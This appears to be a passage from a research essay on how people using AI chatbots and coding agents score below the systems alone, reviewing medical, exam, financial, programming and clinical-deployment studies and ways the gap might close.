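The loss is the AI's score when working alone minus the score of people using it on the same tasks. Researchers seldom measure both. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gathered 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The operator gap is a separate measure, which the main studies could not calculate because they had no group of expert operators.

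In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) objected that almost all standard tests judged a model's output with nobody using the model. In one of their experiments, 342 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, half of them with help from one of four language models and half without. People with a model usually did better than either people or the model alone, but on US foreign policy two of the models did better by themselves. On nutrition, the model with the worst standalone score tied for best as an assistant. There were only six questions per subject, so the result for any one subject is uncertain, but the results suggest that the model with the best test score may not help people most.

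### Medical advice to the public

The central study is a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults in groups that resembled the national population. Participants read about a medical problem as if it were their own. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and each included details unrelated to the illness. Participants then chose the care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

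Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. To get the standalone scores, the researchers gave each model the full text of every scenario and the same two questions 60 times.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
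|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The loss was at least 60 percentage points on conditions and 12 on care.

The models gave people no uplift, either. Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing care, but the control group was better at identifying conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its score at no more than about 48%. Across all four groups, only 43% of the choices of care were right, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and people tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

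The 60-point figure may exaggerate the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that names more has more chances to be right. The choice of care allowed only one answer, and the loss on that measure was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant. The researchers also added the standalone tests after registering their plan for the trial. None of this affects the comparison with the control group, which is the more damaging result.

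The participants had no real symptoms and earned £2.25 each. Someone with real chest pain might take more care with the question, or might panic. The models are also two years old, and we would need separate evidence to know whether newer ones lose less performance with ordinary users.

A hospital could not have predicted this result from the usual exam scores. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical licensing collection. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Conversations with AI-simulated patients also predicted the human results poorly.

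### Exam questions turned into conversations

Users gained nothing in medicine, but they gained a good deal in *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). The researchers chose 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the main study, 650 participants answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They earned ten cents for each right answer. They could not copy and paste the questions, because the researchers reasoned that people with a question of their own have it in their heads and must put it into words. For the standalone score, the researchers gave each model the whole question with its answer options 50 times, without restricting the form of its reply.

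The table shows the share of right answers for participants who went straight to the chatbot.

| | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
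| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In mathematics and physics, people using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points below the model alone, but 14 to 29 points above people without it. Whether that is a loss or a success depends on the alternative. A student who would otherwise have no help gets better answers, while a firm that could have sent the whole question to the model automatically gets worse answers by paying a person to use it.

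People using Llama did almost as well as the model alone in mathematics and far better than it in moral reasoning, though no better there than people without it. As a result, GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Someone choosing between the two on standalone scores might pay a great deal for a lead that mostly disappears when people use them.

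All such comparisons depend on how testers elicit the model's answers. When Chang and colleagues followed a common testing practice and made GPT-4o answer with a single letter, without any working, its score in high school mathematics fell from 85% to about 50%. People using GPT-4o scored 70%, which is well above the model's letter-only score but below the 85% it could reach alone. If a study finds that users outperformed the model, the testers may have failed to get the model's best performance.

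### Where the right answer disappears

A little algebra separates the stages of the loss. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which the system gives a right answer, working from whatever the user has typed. The user then drops some of those right answers, a share *u*. In the other conversations the user reaches the right answer anyway in a share *r*. The assisted score is

*q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)*r*.

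In the Oxford trial, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, so *q* averaged about 69%. The models alone had averaged 94.9%. Performance therefore fell by about 26 percentage points because no right answer appeared on the screen, and by at least another 34 because people didn't report the right answer they saw. They must have failed to report about half of the right answers they saw, or more if some of them would have named the condition without help.

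Performance is first lost when users leave out information the model needs. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

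People may leave out important facts because they don't know the subject well enough to recognize them. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a small experiment in which 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, read the facts of a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant for advice from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important, and the others included 68.1%. The messages were of similar length, so the laypeople had used more of theirs on things that mattered less. With eight people in each group, the exact figures mean little, but the experiment is unusual in comparing experts and laypeople at the same step. Any system that received these messages would have started with different facts from each group.

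Changing the question does as much harm as shortening it. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 on its own but that people using it got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations, the model gave the right answer in 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message was not a close copy of the question, and often it was a related but different question with something essential missing. For example, one test question asks which of four numbers could not have become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. Without the four numbers, it has infinitely many right answers. Across the whole study, only 34% of conversations ran the way a standard test assumes, with the user restating the question, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer.

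The system could fix much of this by asking users about their symptoms, as a doctor does, rather than expecting them to know which ones are important. Some users made this harder by asking closed questions, such as whether a symptom could be due to stress, which invite a short answer about stress.

The models' replies also introduced errors. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One reply to a British participant recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

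Finally, the user has to choose among the model's suggestions. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34% of those the models had suggested. Participants therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Users lost less performance at this last step in the exam questions, where most of the loss with GPT-4o came before any right answer appeared. The printed options probably explain much of the difference, because it is easier to recognise an answer that matches one of four choices than to pick the right illness out of a paragraph that mentions three.

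A study of financial advice isolates the first step almost completely. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write requests for advice on saving and investing. The researchers sent the requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice exactly for their whole lives. Nobody could misread or ignore a reply, so the differences arose from what people wrote and how the model responded. Average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher with requests from people who knew more about finance, and also about 5% higher with requests from people who had used AI for financial guidance before. Some of the extra wealth came from holding more shares, which carry more risk, so it does not prove that the advice was better. But a structured request that the researchers wrote, with full financial details and an explicit reference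 to planning over a lifetime, did get advice that kept spending steadier. The results were similar with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

### When people match or beat the system

Suppose that people pass on everything the system needs. Then *q* equals the standalone score, *s*, and people come out ahead of the system only if

(1 − *s*)*r* > *su*,

which means that they must rescue more wrong answers than they spoil right ones.

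A German trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), shows this happening. In it, 68 medical students diagnosed three written cases of joint and immune disease. Half could use books and websites. The other half did the same and then consulted ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The students with ChatGPT made the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. ChatGPT's own first suggestion was right 71.6% of the time.

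The 34 students with ChatGPT made 102 diagnoses in total. ChatGPT was right in 73 cases, but the students rejected its answer in 8 of those. They still got 79 diagnoses right, six more than ChatGPT, so they must have been right in 14 of the 29 cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

The trial's design removed the first source of loss. Students had to use a prepared prompt and enter the complete case, and they had to redo it if they left anything out. They had also studied internal medicine, and all of them had used language models before. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how members of the public would do, but it is good evidence that the loss isn't inevitable when users enter all the facts and know enough to question the reply.

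The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for users to improve on its answers. If the system scores 71.6% alone, users match that score when they correct its wrong answers at about 2.5 times the rate at which they reject its right ones. At 95%, the ratio rises to 19, so a user who rejected just 5% of the right answers would have to correct 95% of the wrong ones to match the system.

The broader evidence fits this. An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers as *AutoAnalysis* pooled many experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better where people were stronger than the AI, and 0.54 worse where the AI was stronger. The latter case includes ordinary users who go to a system because it knows more than they do.

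In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers mostly newer studies, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of the unassisted. But people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is much of a guide to a particular product. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The Oxford result looks unusually bad beside the 0.53 average. People generally gain something from these systems, though they tend to do worse with them than the systems can do alone.

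People do best when they can check the answer or supply something the system lacks. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants answered questions about documents with an assistant that looked up passages. They did better than the assistant alone with every model. They also had the source document, and a quarter of them preferred to use it together with the assistant. Users can also steer a model towards an answer it rarely gives on its own. GPT-4o alone got some exam questions right less than a tenth of the time. When people using it answered those questions correctly, the model had given the right answer in 49% of the conversations.

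In programming, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, reported that models alone passed 0.67% of their tasks, people alone 18.89%, and people with models 31.11%. They had built the tasks to require both, so the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a smaller difference on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. People with the best form of assistance scored 38.3%, and the AI alone scored 37.7%.

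Other successes don't show whether people using an AI tool did better than the tool alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, reports a randomised trial in which an AI tool made people faster and more accurate at reviewing debt collection cases, but it gives no score for the tool alone.

### Confident guesses

In one of the three cases, the German students' diagnoses became less accurate after they consulted ChatGPT. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and the share of students who diagnosed her correctly fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. ChatGPT suggested the right disease in only 17.6% of the sessions. In 67.6% it suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and the number of students who gave that diagnosis rose from one to 13. Two students avoided this error because they knew enough to ask ChatGPT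 whether the juvenile disease had an age limit.

A system that lacks the facts for an answer can ask for them, report that it can't answer, or guess. An expert who spots a guess loses a little time. Users who can't check a guess can judge it only by its tone, so they accept one that sounds like knowledge. One Oxford participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Current models give little warning when they are wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, between 61% and 93% of the models' failures came without any sign of doubt, depending on the developer. In some of these failures the model had no internal indication that it was uncertain, but a reader could not have told these from guesses. If a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its user discards every answer that expresses doubt, about six to nine wrong answers remain.

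Confident replies may also weaken people's sense of when to be careful. Roemer and colleagues asked the students how sure they were of each diagnosis. In the control group, the surer students were right more often. The other students' average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 out of 10 after they consulted ChatGPT, and their confidence was no longer detectably related to their accuracy. Their accuracy also rose, so they were not overconfident on average, but they had lost a way to pick out the diagnoses that needed a second look. A sample of 34 students is too small to establish how general this is.

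Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were also misled, though less than the others. The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked medical chatbots as the most serious health technology hazard of 2026, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* lists confident wrong diagnoses first among the reasons for the ranking.

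### Is it the user's failure?

A developer could reply that the Oxford models had the knowledge, as their 94.9% shows, and that the people failed to use it. Nobody blames a medical textbook because a reader looked up the wrong page. There is something to this. Some participants saw the right answer and ignored it, and one appears to have withheld facts on purpose to test the model. Paid volunteers may not try very hard, either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowd workers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did, so studies that rely on them may make systems look worse than they would in a workplace. (Small payments for right answers don't change much. In the *ChatBench* pilots, ten cents a question raised accuracy by about three points.)

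The users' limitations don't fully explain the poor results. The Oxford study assigned participants at random, and the control group, using a search engine, named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did. Something about the chatbots made the task harder.

At least one wrong answer can't be explained by the user's wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One model reply correctly recommended emergency care, but the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

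How a system presents its output also affects how well similar people do. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. The students finished 30% sooner, with no measured drop in quality, when an AI highlighted passages in the text, but were neither faster nor better when it wrote summaries. Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford trial, told The Star that users should not have to craft the perfect question and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

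Telling people to be better users is least realistic for those who have no expert to turn to. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues this about people who represent themselves in court, who write the questions most likely to mislead a model and are least able to notice its mistakes. Tests of legal AI tend to assume that a lawyer will read the output, even when developers promote their products as help for people who can't afford one. The paper's argument is based on reasoning rather than a study of these litigants, but it describes the same two losses that the Oxford researchers counted.

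Whether the chatbot or the patient is at fault matters little to a health service deciding whether to put one on its website, because it has to serve its patients as they are. The developer does need to know where right answers are lost, because different losses need different fixes. Suppose the Oxford models had questioned every participant well enough to mention a relevant condition as often as they did when given the full text. If participants had still left out half of the right answers, they would have scored no higher than about 48%.

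## Does the loss shrink as models improve and people gain practice?

The Oxford participants left out symptoms and then failed to report about half of the right answers they saw. A better chatbot might prevent both. It could ask where the pain is, work out what the person needs to know, and finish with one clear instruction instead of several possible illnesses. If systems soon do this for everyone, skill in using them will matter little, and the problems found in a slow trial with ordinary operators will already be fixed in the next model. This objection is stronger because the Oxford models are old.

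### Why the gap might close by itself

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, give the objection a mathematical form. In their model, the quality of a result depends on the system's capacity *θ*, the user's skill *s* (both between 0 and 1) and the effort *x* that the user puts into prompts:

*Q* = 1 − e^(−*θsx*)

Each unit of effort costs the user *k*. A user who weighs quality against effort will stop at a quality of

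1 − *k*/(*θs*).

Suppose that *k* is 0.04, an ordinary operator has a skill of 0.4 and an expert has 0.8. With a system of capacity 0.4, the ordinary operator reaches a quality of 75% and the expert 87.5%. If the capacity doubles to 0.8, they reach 87.5% and 93.75%. The gap halves, from 12.5 points to 6.25, with no change in either operator's skill.

The halving depends on two assumptions. The first is that users can see how good a result is, because otherwise they won't know when to stop. The second is that the same skill matters equally with both systems, which may not be true when an agent that works alone for hours replaces a chatbot.

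Developers can train models to handle vague requests better. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people got results closer to a reference description or image with a model trained to ask clarifying questions than with the untrained version. They replied fewer times, though they read and wrote more text overall. A related weakness is that even leading models do much worse when the details of a task arrive over several messages than when they arrive all at once. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), small models reached 92–100% of their all-at-once performance after extra training.

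That result covers only facts that the user eventually supplies. Some Oxford participants never supplied them, so the model would have had to ask, and asking is harder to evaluate. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers built a health chatbot that seeks context before it answers, and people rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. A patient can find a chatbot helpful and still come away with the wrong diagnosis, so these ratings are weak evidence of accuracy.

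A specialised product doesn't guarantee safe advice either. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the system recommended care within a day or two rather than the emergency department. Its advice also still depended heavily on what people typed. When family or friends made light of the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

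### Similar people with older and newer models

To settle whether the loss shrinks as models improve, researchers would have to give the same tasks to the same kind of people with older and newer systems. Few have done so, and nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with newer models.

The most direct test is Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and release dates. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the strongest scored between 5 and 6 or slightly higher. People with a model averaged about 4.35, however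 good the model was. They improved the drafts of the weakest models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but made the drafts of the strongest worse.

The loss grew as the models got better. The estimate for people with AI comes from only 167 pieces of work, but its 95% range runs from a drop of about 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27 per tenfold increase in computing power, which excludes the half-point gain of the models alone. Merali suggests that people settle for work of a fixed standard. That explanation is incomplete, because a grade of 5 doubled their pay, yet the average grade stayed below 5. Perhaps they could not tell that the AI's draft was already better than their own version.

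Merali also reports that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. The calculation counts people without AI as having a model from November 2022, so the 8% combines the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. Among people who all had AI, more computing power brought no statistically significant saving in time.

This experiment compared people with models, not expert users of AI with ordinary ones. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), comes closer to measuring the operator gap. In its experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 short tasks with no model or with one of 13, the most powerful of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each translator first did one text without help. For every tenfold increase in computing power, those who were slow on that text saved 21.1% of their time, while the fast ones saved 4.9%,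 so better models narrowed the gap in speed. Grades also rose by a quarter of a point out of 7, unlike in the later experiment. Professional translators can check each sentence against the original, which may be why more of the models' improvement carried over to their work.

Jahani and colleagues found a similar narrowing in image generation. They gave 1,893 people ten attempts to reproduce a target image with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 came about 0.19 standard deviations closer to the target, and weaker performers gained more than stronger ones.

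The financial advice study is less encouraging. Users' knowledge of finance made about as much difference with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra as with GPT-5.2, although the two models are only a small step apart.

### Who gains most at work

The best-known field study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered 5,179 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped newer and less skilled agents most. The employer introduced the assistant in stages, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Productivity, measured mainly as problems resolved per hour, rose by 14% on average. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of this research, reports that the assistant did not significantly help the most skilled or experienced agents.

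The assistant used a GPT model from 2020–2021, as Merali notes, so the effect did not require a strong model. Its suggestions seem to have passed on the habits of the best agents, since the weaker agents began to write more like them. A tool that suggests what to say while an agent is helping a customer also requires little from the agent, who doesn't have to think of what to ask it.

"Less experienced" here means new to the job rather than new to AI. The study shows that an AI assistant can narrow the gap between good and poor support agents, but it doesn't compare practised AI users with beginners.

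The gap between operators can shrink because experts get worse while beginners stay the same, which leaves customers no better off. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human agents with AI replied faster, but also that the tool can disrupt the work of top performers.

### Experienced programmers

Programmers who know their work very well may gain nothing from AI, and may not notice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They brought 246 tasks of their own, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code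 editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bomber crews in 1941 also sincerely believed they had hit targets they had missed.

These developers were experts on their own code but had only moderate experience with AI. The trial included no beginners, so it cannot be used to measure the operator gap. It does show why buyers should not treat experts' estimates of how much a tool helps them as measurements.

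METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

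METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the people who expected most from AI did not take part. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without it, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

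Surveying people avoids the recruitment problem but relies on their own estimates, which were wrong in the 2025 trial. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest change in the value of their work of any group, possibly because they remembered the developers' errors in the earlier trial.

The results from the ten returning developers come closest to a test of the same people with newer systems. But the models had improved, many of the developers had switched from code editors to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and they had months of practice by then, so even a precise result could not have shown which of these changes helped.

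### What practice adds

People can learn a lot in one sitting. In the picture experiment, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them unchanged on DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the newer model's advantage. The rest came from the users, who saw what DALL-E 3 could do and wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. They weren't prompting experts and had at most 25 minutes. Stronger and weaker performers benefited about equally from adapting their prompts, so practice helped both groups without clearly closing the gap between them.

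People who have used Claude longer also tend to get better results. The March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, analysed a million conversations sampled from one week in February, around the release of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference fell to about 3 points among people who brought the same narrow type of task, and was 4 points after further controls for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

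The difference may come from practice or from the kind of person who signs up early. People who got poor results may also have left before February, which would make the remaining veterans look more skilled than their original group was. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The four-point advantage is small compared with the losses in the Oxford trial, though the two measures are too different to compare directly.

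The experienced users also more often refined an answer through several exchanges and less often handed over a task with a single instruction. A course could teach that habit, but neither the picture experiment nor the Economic Index tested one. Both show what people learn on their own, so they may understate what good instruction could add.

### Better system, better interface or better operator

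Three changes can each close the operator gap. A better system gives more correct answers to the same prompts. A better interface helps the same person write more useful prompts, for instance by asking for the patient's age and symptoms one at a time. Training teaches people what to type, doubt or check. It matters which change closed the gap, because a hospital can order a training course or ask for a new form next month, but it can't improve the underlying model.

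An interface can change people's behaviour even when the model stays the same. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, its programming agent, with its chat and office products. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of work, users left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code, even when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models. People choose their own product, so some of the difference may come from who uses Claude Code.

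Interfaces designed to help users can also make results worse. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes poor results in long conversations to models misreading what users mean, and reports that rewriting the users' messages recovers much of the lost performance. But in the picture experiment, automatic rewriting by GPT-4 removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3. The rewrites added details and changed the meaning, when people were trying to copy one particular image. Rewriting helps if the rewriter understands the user correctly, but it can introduce the same kind of misreading it is meant to fix.

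A trial could separate the three changes by varying each one independently. Researchers would divide ordinary operators at random among the eight combinations of old or new model, plain or guided interface, and course or no course. Experts would do the same tasks with each of the four combinations of model and interface. Some invented results show how to read such a trial:

| Change from the starting point | Ordinary operators | Experts | Operator gap |
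|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| New model | 62% | 86% | 24 points |
| Guided interface | 66% | 82% | 16 points |
| Course for ordinary operators | 64% | 80% | 16 points |
| All three | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

The new model raises ordinary operators' score by 12 points but closes only 6 points of the gap, because the experts improve too. The three changes close 6, 14 and 14 points when made separately, a total of 34, but only 20 when made together. The effects of the guided interface and the course partly overlap, since both get the user to supply missing facts, so a hospital that has paid for one may gain little from the other. Results for the remaining combinations, which are not in the table, would show where the overlap lies.

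People who take a course also spend time with the system. The group without a course should therefore get the same number of hours to practise, or researchers will mistake the effect of practice for the effect of teaching. Everyone should also get tasks they have not seen before.

Researchers can send old prompts to a new model, as Jahani and colleagues did, with little extra work. This shows what the model contributes when users change nothing. It worked well with DALL-E because the model had no memory of earlier prompts. In a conversation, the user's second message depends on the first reply, so researchers can't replay the exchange with another model and assume the user would have written the same messages.

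### When the agent does the work

The formula that predicts a closing gap holds the user's skill fixed as the system improves, but more capable agents may require different skills. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten lines of code can read them, while someone who tells an agent to rebuild a billing system has to decide what counts as finished, which files and accounts the agent may touch, and how to check several hours of work. On this view, the difficulty moves from writing prompts to setting goals, granting permissions and supervising, and people who are skilled at prompting may be beginners at these tasks.

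Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest test of this view. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

An automatic classifier rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by knowing exactly which rules a Python script had to enforce. Anthropic then compared sessions that matched on kind of work, month, subject and estimated value. Verified success, which required hard evidence such as a passed test, occurred in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions with intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases,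 compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Part of that gap may come from the method. The classifier rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by who corrected whom. Users who ask for tests are more likely to end up with a passed test as evidence of success, and a session that goes badly can make its user look like a novice. However, there was still a gap in at least partial success, a looser measure that did not require hard evidence. The rate was 77% for novices and 91–92% for the more expert groups.

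A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. This supports half of the objection. Agents have made knowing how to code much less important, but knowledge of the problem remains valuable. Both groups improved over the seven months and the five-point gap stayed the same, so there is no sign that better models were closing it, although seven months is a short period and the users and their tasks kept changing.

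The new difficulty is clearest in checking. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an online experiment in which people built websites. Those with a coding agent did the first task more accurately, but they understood their code less well and were no more accurate when they had to extend it. Among the agent users, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. A test that stopped at the first submission would have found no gap between novice and expert operators. The published data include only 54 websites, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

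Users may not notice what they have failed to learn. The participants preferred the agents even though their understanding suffered. The survey for the June Economic Index linked answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude, and 68% said they learned more with AI. Anthropic warns that skills can erode even while people report learning.

Unchecked work can also create problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Faros did not assign AI at random, so other changes in these teams may have contributed. The pattern still fits the idea that agents make code easier to produce but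 people have to check it.

Experienced developers seem to have some idea of when they need to check an agent's work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on 13 observed working sessions and 99 survey responses from professionals with at least three years' experience. These developers planned the work, gave agents only a few tasks at a time and kept complex or business-critical code for themselves. They did not always read everything the agent wrote. A novice with the same agent lacks their judgement about when to check, and a more fluent agent gives fewer signs that its work needs checking.

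There is less evidence about permissions. Anthropic has tracked how often people let Claude Code act without approving each step, but those counts don't measure whether people understood what the agent might do. An expert might approve everything on a disposable test machine, at little risk, while a clerk might do the same on the payroll system without knowing there was a choice.

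## What changes when ordinary staff must run, maintain and repair the system?

In a typical trial, a person uses a working system for about an hour, after somebody else has connected it, chosen its settings and decided which files it may open. In a clinic or an office, the staff must do this work themselves or call a supplier to do it.

Watson-Watt's three tasks have counterparts for AI. *Operating* a system means using it on a normal workday, with the usual workload and interruptions and the workplace's own cameras, computers and internet connection. *Maintaining* it means keeping the settings right, controlling what the system and its users can reach, keeping its data connections working, and checking it again when the supplier changes the model. *Repairing* it means noticing a fault, stopping the system, undoing what it did, and working without it in the meantime. Noticing the fault may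 be the hardest part because a faulty AI system may keep producing fluent answers, whereas a dead radar screen is obvious.

### Dim rooms and slow connections

Thailand's health ministry set out to screen 60% of the country's diabetes patients each year for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed the back of each patient's eye and emailed the pictures to a specialist, who usually replied within one or two weeks. Google had an AI system that could read the pictures while the patient waited.

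Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. It sped up screening when it worked well. But Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject photographs below a quality threshold. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's report on the study.

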